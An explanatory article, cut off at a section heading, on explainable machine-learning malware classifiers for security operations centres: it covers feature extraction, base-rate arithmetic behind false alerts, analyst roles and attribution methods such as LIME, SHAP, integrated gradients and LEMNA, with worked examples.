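# Explainable malware classification for security operations centres

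## How a file is flagged and what an analyst must decide

Malware is software designed to do harm, such as stealing data, encrypting a company's files for ransom or giving an outsider control of a machine. A malware classifier is a program that estimates whether a file is malware. For decades antivirus products relied mainly on signatures, which are fixed patterns from known samples, and they still use them. Signatures miss malware that nobody has catalogued, so vendors and researchers added classifiers that learn from large collections of labelled files. A learned classifier can catch new malware, but it usually returns only a score. Explainable malware classification is the attempt to add information that lets a person judge whether to act on that score.

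The analyst usually works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, sorts security alerts and starts the response. Crowley (2025) found in *SANS SOC Survey 2025* that SOC teams most commonly have two to ten people and that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock. In that survey, 85% of respondents named alerts from endpoint security software, which runs on individual laptops and servers, as their main trigger for a response. The figure for 2026 was 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS*. Suspicious files are part of the daily work, though not every endpoint alert concerns a file.

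### From file to score

Suppose an employee downloads a Windows program from a link in an email, and the laptop's security software scans it before it runs. The program is in the Portable Executable (PE) format, the standard for Windows programs, with headers that describe the file and sections that hold its code, data and resources. One section has very high entropy, the program imports functions that write into another process's memory, and it has no valid digital signature.

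Before a classifier can use any of this, software must turn the file into numbers, a step called feature extraction. Static features come from the file as it lies on disk. Header fields give such things as the compilation time and the size of each section. The import table lists the Windows functions that the program expects to call; two in the example file, `WriteProcessMemory` and `CreateRemoteThread`, allow one program to place code inside another and start it there. Signature fields show whether a publisher signed the file and with what certificate. Entropy measures how unpredictable a section's bytes are. If $p_i$ is the share of bytes with the value $i$, the entropy is

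$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The byte entropy of a file section is 0 when all the bytes are the same and 8 bits when all 256 values are equally common. Ordinary machine code and text stay well below 8. Compressed and encrypted data come close to it, so a section at 7.9 suggests that the author packed the program, which means compressing or encrypting the real code so that it is unpacked in memory when the program runs.

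All three properties have innocent explanations. Commercial installers contain compressed data, debuggers write into other processes' memory, and small developers often have no certificate. A malicious loader that hides its payload and then injects it into a trusted process would show the same properties.

Other inputs need more work to obtain. A classifier can take the raw bytes, without hand-made features. A disassembler can recover the program's call graph, in which each node is a function and each edge is a call from one function to another. An isolated environment (a sandbox) can run the program and log its system calls, file changes and network traffic. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) explains that packing and obfuscation defeat much static analysis, while running the file works better against both but takes more resources and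 covers only some of what the program could do. This matters a good deal for the example file, because the interesting code is probably inside the high-entropy section.

Different inputs suit different models. For tables of static features the usual choice is boosted trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the highest section entropy exceeds 7.2, that ends in a number. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors of the sum so far, and the score is

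$$s(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x)\Big)$$

where $f_m(x)$ is the output of tree $m$ for file $x$ and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Networks on raw bytes, of which MalConv is the best known, slide learned filters along the byte sequence. They have not made hand-made features obsolete: in 2018 the creators of the first EMBER dataset reported that boosted trees slightly outperformed a MalConv model on the same files, as Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, recount. Graph neural networks give each function in a call graph a list of numbers, update it repeatedly from the function's neighbours, and pool the results into one score. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, suit sandbox logs.

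A person can follow a single small decision tree, but not hundreds of trees or a deep network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* (Manthena, Shajarian and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates transparent models from opaque ones that need a post-hoc explanation, which is computed afterwards for a model that was not designed to be readable.

Engineers still have to turn the score into a verdict. A raw score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that the file is malicious, so they may calibrate the scores by fitting a curve on held-out files to match observed frequencies. They then choose a threshold. Alharbi and Syed's proposed triage system uses the threshold that catches 95% of malware in a validation set, and ranks each week's files by calibrated score so that investigators start with the highest-scoring ones. Many products use two thresholds and label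 files that score between them as uncertain. The example file scores above the upper threshold, and an alert appears in the SOC's queue.

### The benchmark

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is the current public benchmark for these classifiers. It covers 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDF documents. All first appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products, between September 2023 and December 2024. For each Windows program, the dataset has 2,568 numbers drawn from headers, imports, byte statistics, signatures, 76 string patterns and 88 kinds of parsing warning. The release includes code for downloading the original files from VirusTotal but not the files themselves, so the dataset is easier to use with boosted trees than with models that need raw bytes or call graphs.

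The labels come from antivirus products too. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products detected it after a waiting period, counted it as benign if none did, and discarded everything in between. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it removes the files that only a few products detected, which are probably the ones analysts most need help with.

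Their baseline, 500 boosting rounds on a year of files, detected 94.48% of the malware from the following twelve weeks while wrongly flagging 1% of benign files. The area under its ROC curve, which is the chance that a random malicious file scores above a random benign one, was over 0.99. (The paper gives both 0.9949 and 0.9969.) The team also assembled a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first. On these files, the area under the ROC curve fell to 0.954, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which drops when a larger share of alerts are false, fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Part of the second fall is due to scarcity, since the team mixed a few thousand malicious files into 303,000 benign ones. But malware from families absent from the training data was scarcer still, at 2,709 files, and its precision-recall area was 0.899, so files that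 evade antivirus products are also harder for this classifier to detect.

### Why most alerts are false

A 1% false-positive rate sounds low. Whether it is low enough depends on how rare malware is among the files a classifier scans. Suppose that an organisation's classifier processes 100,000 files a day, that 0.1% of them are malicious, and that it detects 95% of malware and wrongly flags 0.5% of benign files. There are 100 malicious files, of which it catches 95. There are 99,900 benign files, and 0.5% of those is about 500. The SOC receives some 595 alerts, and about 16% of them are real. In general, with a share $\pi$ of malicious files, detection rate $d$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of alerts that are real is

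$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The false-positive rate dominates the result:

| False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

The figures in the lower rows are too favourable, because a threshold strict enough to reduce false alerts would also miss more malware than is assumed in the table. The classifier in the second row would be right in 99.5% of its alerts on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and benign files, like the one in EMBER2024, but it is right in only 16% of its alerts in deployment.

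*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) traces this argument to Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy and calls the constraint a main cause of alert fatigue two decades later. At ten minutes each, 595 alerts take about 99 hours, or twelve eight-hour shifts, and analysts would spend ten of those shifts on harmless files.

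### Who decides what, and how fast

SOCs commonly sort their analysts into three levels, though no formal standard prescribes them, as Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Hype to ROI*. They describe a first-level analyst as having up to two years' experience and following written playbooks. A second-level analyst has three to five years and connects evidence across systems, and a third-level analyst has six or more and does deep technical work. Job titles vary, but a flagged file can concern four people.

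The first-line analyst triages each alert, making a quick first decision to close, investigate or escalate it. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, watched five of these analysts think aloud through 400 investigations at a commercial SOC. The analysts took a median of four actions per alert, and eight when the alert came from a successful attack. They gathered context about the machine involved in 97% of the investigations, but evidence about the alleged attack in only 58%. In 24 cases they gave a "404" (page not found) reply as a direct reason to dismiss the alert. All five had about three months' experience and the alerts came from network traffic and logs, so the numbers may not apply to files. Still, triage this brief leaves no time for an explanation that takes a quarter of an hour to read.

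Estimates of the time per alert vary with the depth of the work. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) gives a typical window of one to five minutes. *SherAgent* (2026) reports from a user study that triaging and investigating one high-severity alert takes 10 to 20 minutes. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a vendor survey, reports a median of about 45 minutes for a thorough investigation.

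An incident responder takes over what the first line escalates, works out how far the attack has spread and decides what to shut off. For the example file, that could mean isolating the laptop, resetting the employee's passwords and searching other machines for the same program. Delay gives the intruder time to reach other machines. Casoria and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike's average "breakout time" for 2024, the interval between an intruder's first foothold and the move to another machine, as 48 minutes. But the responder can also harm the business by cutting off a server it needs.

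The reverse engineer takes the program apart to establish what it can do, whether it belongs to a known family and what traces it leaves. This can take hours or days. Many SOCs have nobody who can do this work. Crowley lists digital forensics, a related specialism, among the functions that a typical SOC outsources.

The person who maintains the model, at the vendor or in the SOC, sets the threshold, looks for a common cause behind a run of false alerts, and decides when to retrain, since classifiers become less reliable as software changes. This work is done over weeks and seldom involves ruling on a single file. An explanation that helps the maintainer, such as one showing that the model depends suspiciously on one header field, may be useless to a first-line analyst who has five minutes to judge a file.

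### What analysts mean by a false positive

The arithmetic above treats every alert as either right or wrong, but in *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) found that analysts do not quite see alerts that way. The three Oxford researchers started from a contradiction between academics, who took false positives to be a central burden of SOC work, and practitioners in an earlier interview study, who did not consider them a significant problem. They surveyed 20 practitioners online, then interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs, five of them in Britain, and coded the transcripts by theme. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 18 agreed that detection and first analysis need a human.

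The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement, of the share of false alarms at one SOC. When the researchers pressed interviewees, most of the supposed false positives turned out to be what one interviewee called benign triggers, alarms that correctly detect a condition the organisation has a legitimate reason for. For example, a rule that detects vulnerable versions of Java fires all day in a company that has chosen to keep old ones. One SOC had a customer who sold a product called a drop table, and every sale set off the alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command.

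For files, an example of a benign trigger would be a remote-support tool, bought by the IT department, that injects code into other programs. A classifier that flags the tool has detected real code injection, so more training on malware will not help, but a note that the IT department installed the tool would.

Interviewees also complained about closed commercial products whose alarms came with a one-sentence description and proprietary logic, and some said they lost respect for such alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that a good alarm should be reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable. Their sample was small and recruited through contacts, and the tools were mostly rule-based. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used machine learning for security monitoring, whereas 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, according to SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey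 Insights* (2026). The study's findings about explanations therefore apply to learned classifiers mainly by analogy.

A later measurement supports the point about benign triggers. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115 million network alerts from the SOC of an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. In the second part of that period, the SOC received about 25,000 alerts a day. Of these, 49% were benign triggers, 27% were failed attacks, and 0.01% belonged to successful attacks; the researchers could not classify the rest. Automatic blocking dealt with almost half of the alerts, leaving about 13,764 a day for a team of nine. The data come from one unusually open research network and include no endpoint alerts.

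Figures from 2026 are less rigorous and vary widely. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a Ponemon Institute survey that found an average of 4,330 alerts a day, of which analysts investigate 37%. Prophet Security reports a median of roughly 100 a day and a mean near 1,000. Companies that sell AI for SOCs commissioned both surveys, which may define an alert differently. *SherAgent* describes one SOC where filtering and removing duplicates reduce thousands of raw alerts a day to hundreds of high-priority ones, which suggests how the survey figures could be consistent.

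### Two distinctions and a shared vocabulary

Analysts who ask why a file raised an alert may want a model explanation or a threat explanation. A model explanation describes why the classifier gave its score. For the example file, it might be that the high-entropy section and the missing signature contributed most. A threat explanation describes what the file does, what evidence shows it and what follows for the organisation. For the same file, it might include the finding that the program unpacks hidden code, writes it into the browser's process and contacts an outside server, along with the sandbox log as evidence and a recommendation to isolate the laptop. A classifier can reach a correct verdict even if nobody has a threat explanation, and a reverse engineer can produce a complete threat explanation without knowing anything about the classifier.

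An explanation of a classifier's decision is faithful to the degree that it reports what the classifier used, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to an expert. If the classifier flagged the example file mainly because of an odd compilation date, an explanation that lists the memory-writing imports would be plausible but unfaithful. An analyst might well dismiss the faithful explanation, which lists the date, as nonsense. Alharbi and Syed check whether the top features fit the behaviours on record for a file, and they treat agreement as a sign of plausibility, not of correctness. Manthena and colleagues use the related term fidelity for how closely an explanation matches the model's prediction. Fidelity is a weaker requirement than faithfulness because different lines of reasoning can arrive at the same prediction.

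Threat explanations need common names for behaviour, which ATT&CK and the Malware Behavior Catalog both supply. ATT&CK, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques based on real incidents. Each technique has a number. For example, writing code into another process is T1055, process injection. The Malware Behavior Catalog lists malware objectives and behaviours for use in labels and reports, with links to ATT&CK where they apply.

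The open-source tool capa searches the file itself for combinations of imported functions, constants and instructions that its rules associate with a capability. Many rules include ATT&CK or Malware Behavior Catalog identifiers. A match shows that the program contains code for a behaviour, but not that the behaviour has occurred. In the example file, capa might find the injection functions but miss everything inside the packed section.

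Researchers and practitioners hold four main views about what should accompany the score. The first is that the alert should show the features that pushed the score towards malicious or benign. The second is that it should describe what the program does and point to the code or logged actions that show it. The third is that a language model should collect the evidence and write the analyst a report. The fourth is that analysts need reasons for the score less than they need accurate alerts and context about the incident, such as whose machine it is and whether the organisation already knows the program.

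## First view: explain the score by the features that produced it

If the alert on the example file gives only a score of 0.95, an analyst who doubts it doesn't know what to check. If the alert adds that the score rests mainly on the high-entropy section and the memory-writing imports, the analyst can check those two for an innocent cause, such as an installer's compressed data or a debugger's normal work. If both have one, most of the grounds for the verdict are gone. Supporters of this view argue that only this kind of explanation lets an analyst check a verdict this way, because an account of what the program does could be true even if the classifier relied on something else.

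The argument is even stronger for the person who maintains the model. Two classifiers with equal accuracy on a test set can depend on different features, and one of those features may stop predicting malware next month. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reports experiments with simulated and human users in which explanations helped users choose between models, improve an untrustworthy classifier and work out why it should not be trusted. None of those classifiers dealt with malware, but someone who maintains a malware classifier has the same tasks.

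### Reasons read off a linear model

This view needs no approximation when the classifier is linear. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, built a detector for Android apps that represents each app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests, the sensitive functions it calls and the network addresses in its code. Their data contained about 545,000 different strings. A linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin, learned one weight $w_s$ for each string $s$. The score of an app $x$ is the sum of the weights of its strings:

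$$f(x) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s$$

Drebin flags the app if the sum exceeds a threshold. The weights in that sum also explain the decision, so Drebin only has to pick the strings with the largest weights and insert them into ready-made sentences, for example that the app communicates with a certain host. On apps from 2010 to 2012, it detected 94% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of benign apps.

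Arp and colleagues then checked whether the top five strings matched what analysts knew about four malware families. FakeInstaller sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, and four of its top five strings concerned telephony or text messages. GoldDream sends stolen data to a server, and the server's name ranked second. Most false alarms were benign apps that send text messages and read sensitive data. A user who sees those reasons can judge whether the app needs to do so.

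The calls and permissions for sending messages usually occur together, so training split the weight for this one behaviour among four strings in FakeInstaller's list, giving them between 0.52 and 1.12 each. A behaviour that leaves only one trace in the code might therefore rank higher without being more important. More complicated methods also have this weakness.

Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2021) found further problems when they rebuilt the detector for *A Deep Dive inside DREBIN*. The number of strings with positive weights varied from four to more than a hundred per app, so the top five might account for nearly all of one app's score and a small part of another's. A reader who sees a weight of 0.966 for one string cannot tell which case applies. The top five also differed within families. Across 142 samples of the DroidKungFu family, they included 48 different strings. A linear model's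 full list of weights accounts exactly for its score, but a list of five is a summary, and it would be more useful if it gave each string's share of the total.

A neural network has no such list. Suppose one unit computes $\max(0, h + i - 1)$, where $h$ is 1 if the file has a high-entropy section and $i$ is 1 if it has the memory-writing imports. The unit outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The entropy has no fixed weight, because its effect depends on the imports. A real network combines thousands of such units. Boosted trees behave similarly, since each test in a tree applies only to files that passed the tests above it.

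*Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* notes that the most popular Android detectors used linear models because people could identify the most influential features.

The same work, published in 2018, extends the approach to nonlinear models by replacing the fixed weights with the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each feature at one particular file. The other post-hoc methods in this section are also meant to produce something like Drebin's list from a model that does not contain one. Most output a feature attribution, a number for each feature that measures how far it pushed the score towards malicious or benign.

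### LIME: a simple model fitted around one file

The example file has three notable properties: high entropy (H), the memory-writing imports (I) and no valid signature (U, for unsigned). Suppose that an engineer can ask the classifier to score altered versions of the file in which some of these properties have ordinary benign values, and that it returns these scores:

| Properties kept | None | H | I | U | H, I | H, U | I, U | H, I, U |
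|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, works from such a table without any knowledge of the classifier's internals. It makes many altered copies of the file, obtains a score for each, and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. It then fits a linear model $g$ to the scores and reports the coefficients as the explanation. In symbols, it looks for the $g$ that minimises

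$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for the copy $z$, $D$ is the distance from the original file $x$, $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the number of features small.

The width of the neighbourhood strongly affects the coefficients. If all eight versions in the table count equally and there is no penalty, the coefficients are 0.36 for H, 0.46 for I and 0.09 for U. If the neighbourhood is so narrow that only the original and the three versions with one property removed count, they become 0.50, 0.60 and 0.10. The order is the same in this example, but the second fit gives a file with none of the three properties a score of −0.25, which is impossible. Both fits are valid straight-line approximations of a curved surface, but they cover different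 parts of it. Real files have too many features to score every version, so LIME samples versions at random, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as one reason to treat its explanations as uncertain.

### SHAP: the score divided among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from a problem in game theory: how to divide a payout among players who earned it together. The Shapley value gives each player the average of what that player adds, over every order in which the players could join. In SHAP, the players are features and the payout is the score. If $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and there are $n$ features in the full set $N$, the attribution for feature $i$ is

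$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. For the example file there are six orders, and each row below gives what every property adds when it joins:

| Order of joining | H adds | I adds | U adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, I, U | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
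| H, U, I | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| I, H, U | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| I, U, H | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| U, H, I | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| U, I, H | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.458 | 0.083 |

The averages sum to 0.90, the difference between the starting score of 0.05 and the file's score of 0.95. An alert would probably show them as three bars, with the longest for the imports, a slightly shorter one for the entropy and a much shorter one for the missing signature.

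The entropy (H) alone raises the score by 0.20 and the imports (I) alone raise it by 0.30, but together they raise it by 0.80. The Shapley value splits the extra 0.30 that comes from combining them between the two properties, so the bars do not show that the entropy and the imports matter mostly together.

This can mislead an analyst. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the analyst finds a harmless reason for the high entropy. Subtracting entropy's 0.358 from the score of 0.95 leaves 0.592, which suggests that the classifier would flag the file anyway. But a file with only I and U scores 0.45, below the threshold. An explanation could report the interaction as a fourth number, but hundreds of features form tens of thousands of pairs.

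The interaction's apparent size also depends on the scale. For boosted trees, software often explains the log-odds, which is the trees' total before the squeezing step. The combination accounts for 11% of the total contribution of H and I on the log-odds scale and 38% on the score scale. An analyst comparing bars from two products therefore needs to know which scale each uses.

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for SHAP is a uniqueness theorem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates its three conditions. The starting score and the attributions must add up to the model's score; an absent feature must receive zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, its attribution must not fall. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three. However, the theorem applies only after someone has chosen $v$, and that choice affects the attributions.

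A classifier needs a value for every feature, so there is no neutral way to leave one out. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), Lundberg and Lee originally defined $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the observed features. A common alternative is to fill in the missing features with values from other files, whether or not the combination makes sense.

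Suppose that a classifier uses only the entropy, returning 0.9 when it is high and 0.1 otherwise, and that half of all files have high entropy. These same files all have a section name left by a packing tool. Under the original definition, the entropy and the section name receive 0.2 each, although the classifier ignores the name. If random values fill the gaps, the entropy receives 0.4 and the name receives 0. A maintainer needs the second answer, but computing it involves scoring files that have the packer's name and low entropy. No such files exist in the data, so the classifier's scores for them may be arbitrary.

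The general form of SHAP needs no access to the model's internals, but it needs the model's scores for many subsets of features. Three features have eight subsets, and the 2,568 features of a Windows program in EMBER2024 have $2^{2568}$, so software has to sample them. A much faster algorithm for boosted trees uses the tree structure directly, which makes SHAP practical for those models.

### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

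An analyst with access to the network's internals can trace the score back to the input features instead of probing the network from outside. The simplest way is to take the gradient of the score with respect to each feature, but this gradient shrinks when the classifier is confident. If the network's last step is a sigmoid, which converts a total into a score $s$ between 0 and 1, the slope of that step is $s(1-s)$. The slope is 0.25 at a score of 0.5, 0.0475 at 0.95 and about 0.001 at 0.999, so even the features responsible for a confident verdict can have small gradients.

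Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this by adding up gradients along a path. The engineer chooses a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of evidence. The software moves in small steps along a straight line from the baseline to the file $x$, computes the gradient at every step, averages the results and multiplies by the distance that each feature has travelled:

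$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. For a network that computes $F = h \times i$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a file at (1, 1), the gradient with respect to $h$ at step $\alpha$ is $\alpha$, which averages 0.5 along the path, and the same holds for $i$. Each feature receives half of the score, so integrated gradients splits a joint effect much as SHAP does.

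For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, and the method's inventors recommend a baseline whose score is near zero. Malware has no obvious equivalent. A table of zeros would describe a program with no sections, no size and no compilation date, and an average of benign programs doesn't describe any real program. The points along the path are also unrealistic. Halfway along it, the feature for importing `WriteProcessMemory` can have a value of 0.5, although a real program either imports the function or doesn't. The method also needs a model with gradients, which excludes boosted trees because their output changes in jumps.

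Layer-wise relevance propagation, introduced by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, needs no baseline. It starts with the score at the output and passes it down through the network layer by layer, with each unit dividing its share among the units that fed it. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents the method as a generalisation of the linear case, in which input $x_i$ contributes exactly $w_i x_i$. If $z_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ multiplied by the weight of its connection to unit $j$, a common rule for the relevance $R_i$ is

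$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{k} z_{kj}\big)}\; R_j$$

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 0.6 and its three inputs contributed 3, 2 and −1, a total of 4. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the inputs receive 0.45, 0.30 and −0.15, which sum to 0.6. The small term $\varepsilon$ prevents division by a number close to zero, but it absorbs some of the relevance. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used $\varepsilon = 1$ in the last layer of a network for tissue images. With that value, the three inputs would receive a total of only 0.48.

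Relevance propagation requires access to every weight and activation, and engineers often apply different rules to different layers. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it can also give different attributions for two networks that return the same score for every input. Integrated gradients and SHAP do not have this theoretical defect. With relevance propagation, a vendor that merges two layers to make a product faster could change the explanations without changing any verdicts.

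### LEMNA: a method for security data

In *LEMNA*, Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) objected that existing methods suited images better than security data. A few wrongly highlighted pixels at the edge of an object do little harm, but one wrongly highlighted byte can change how an analyst reads an instruction. They identified two assumptions in LIME that often fail for programs: that the score is roughly linear near the file, and that features act independently.

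LEMNA begins as LIME does, by blanking out random subsets of features and scoring the results, so it needs no access to the network. Instead of one linear model it fits a mixture of $K$ of them:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,(\beta_k x + \epsilon_k) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{j=2}^{M} \lvert \beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)} \rvert \le S$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of component $k$, $\beta_k$ holds its coefficients for the $M$ features, and $\epsilon_k$ is noise. The fitting procedure alternates between assigning each altered copy to a component and refitting each component to its copies. LEMNA takes the component that best matches the classifier near the original file and reports the features with the largest coefficients. The constraint on the right, called a fused lasso, limits the differences between the coefficients of neighbouring features. With a small $S$, adjacent bytes get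 similar coefficients and appear in the explanation as a group, which suits machine code because a single instruction usually spans several bytes.

Two linear models fit the eight scores for the example file better than one. The line 0.35 + 0.50H + 0.10U exactly fits the four versions with the imports, and another line fits the four without them to within 0.0125. A single line fitted to all eight misses the original file's score by 0.075. But if LEMNA divided the copies in this way, its chosen component could not measure the effect of the imports, because every copy assigned to it has them.

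Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on a network that finds where functions begin in machine code and on a PDF malware classifier with 135 yes-or-no features. On the PDF classifier, LEMNA's local error was less than a quarter of LIME's. They set the limit $S$ to 0.0001 for machine code but to 10,000 for the PDF features, which they considered relatively independent. A limit of 10,000 constrains almost nothing, so the improvement on malware came from the mixture, not from the grouping of neighbours.

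They also used the explanations to correct the classifiers, which is the best direct evidence here that explanations help the people who maintain them. For each misclassified PDF file, they made several copies with random values for the five features that LEMNA identified as causing the error, then added the copies to the training data and retrained the network. Among 3,000 test files, missed malware fell from 28 to 10 and false alarms from 13 to 5. The misclassified files appear to have come from the same test set, so the gain on new files may be smaller.

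The methods differ in what they require, and this determines who can use them:

| Method | Access to the classifier | What someone must choose |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Scores only | Width of the neighbourhood, number of features |
| SHAP | Scores only; the faster version for trees needs the trees | What replaces an absent feature |
| LEMNA | Scores only | Number of copies, number of components, limit $S$ |
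| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Baseline |
| Relevance propagation | All weights and activations | Rule for each layer |

A SOC that buys a closed product usually has none of this access. Even methods that need only the model's scores require a way to submit altered feature values, and a product that returns only a verdict provides too little information to fit an explanation. In practice, the vendor must compute the explanation and include it in the alert.

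### Models that people can read

If approximations are troublesome, one solution is to train a model that needs none. Manthena and colleagues found that research on explainable malware detection concentrates on Android, but Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks*, worked with Windows programs, using the 800,000 labelled files of the original EMBER dataset. A Logic Explained Network is a neural network whose inputs are yes-or-no statements that a person can understand, and whose training favours the use of few inputs. For each file it yields a rule that joins the relevant statements, some of them negated, with "and". A rule for the whole malware class joins the most useful of these with "or":

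$$\phi_{\text{file}} = \bigwedge_{j \in A} (\neg)\,x_j \qquad\qquad \phi_{\text{class}} = \bigvee_{\phi \in B} \phi$$

$A$ is the set of relevant statements and $B$ is the set of selected file rules. One published rule matches files that have a high-entropy section and no signature, as the example file does. Another combines high entropy with a section that the program can both write to and execute. A cybersecurity expert judged that all the rules shown were meaningful reasons for suspicion. Such a rule makes it explicit that two properties count together, unlike a row of SHAP bars, but harmless software can also match it.

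Anthony and colleagues selected the file rules for the class by precision, the share of files matching a rule that are malicious, to reduce false alarms. The procedure first sets the required precision to the network's own, then lowers it and then raises it for as long as the combined rule becomes more accurate.

With 1,000 features, the Logic Explained Network reached an accuracy of 92.3% and wrongly flagged 6.5% of benign files. The best comparable figures quoted from earlier work on ordinary networks are 95% and 4.8%. That gap looks small. Other readable methods did much worse. On a sample of 5,000 files, systems that learn logical descriptions reached at most 72%, against 87% for the Logic Explained Network. But neither false-positive rate is usable in a SOC. At 6.5%, the organisation in the earlier example would receive about 6,500 false alerts a day along with 91 real ones. A fair comparison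 would fix the false-positive rate at a tolerable level, such as 0.1%, and measure how much malware each model detects at that rate.

A second gap lies between the network and its rules. The network produces the verdict, and the rules meant to explain it may give a different one. Anthony and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of files on which the rules and the network agree. Their selection procedure gave higher fidelity and shorter rules than the standard one. However, they tested this on 25,000 files with 5 to 30 features, while the 92.3% accuracy comes from the full dataset with 1,000 features. Rules for the more accurate network could be less faithful, or much longer and therefore hard to read.

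A surrogate tree is a model separate from the classifier it explains. An engineer runs the existing classifier on many files, then trains a small decision tree to predict the classifier's verdicts instead of the true labels. With a threshold of 0.5, the example classifier flags only the versions that have both H and I, so a tree with one split on entropy and one on imports reproduces all eight verdicts. The tree shows the interaction clearly and omits the signature, which never changed a verdict.

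High fidelity can also be uninformative. In the earlier example, the classifier raised 595 alerts among 100,000 files, so a tree that labels every file benign would agree with it 99.4% of the time. Anyone who quotes a surrogate's fidelity to a malware classifier should at least give it separately for the files the classifier flagged.

### Explanation by removal

Another approach explains a malicious verdict by finding the smallest set of elements whose removal would make the verdict benign. Pevný and Dědič (2020), in *Nested Multiple Instance Learning in Modelling of HTTP network traffic*, used this idea to explain why a model had classified a computer as infected from five minutes of its web traffic. Checking every combination of requests would take too long, so at each step their greedy procedure removes all requests to the server whose removal lowers the score most. The analyst receives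 a list of servers, which a SOC can look up or block without knowing anything about machine learning.

For the example file and a threshold of 0.5, removing the imports lowers the score to 0.35 and removing the entropy lowers it to 0.45. Either change reverses the verdict, whereas a valid signature would only lower the score to 0.85. A greedy search stops after removing the imports because they cause the larger fall, so an analyst who sees only that result won't learn that the entropy was just as necessary. If instead two features are each sufficient for the verdict, removing one does not change the verdict, and the search has to remove both.

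Pevný and Dědič assume that malware adds requests to a computer's normal traffic and removes none. That is reasonable for web traffic but less so for files, where absences such as a missing signature count as evidence. To test the effect of a missing signature, an analyst has to imagine the program with one rather than remove something from it. Deleting an import or a section also leaves a program that would probably not run, so the classifier has to score something unlike the files it learned from.

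### Heatmaps over malware images

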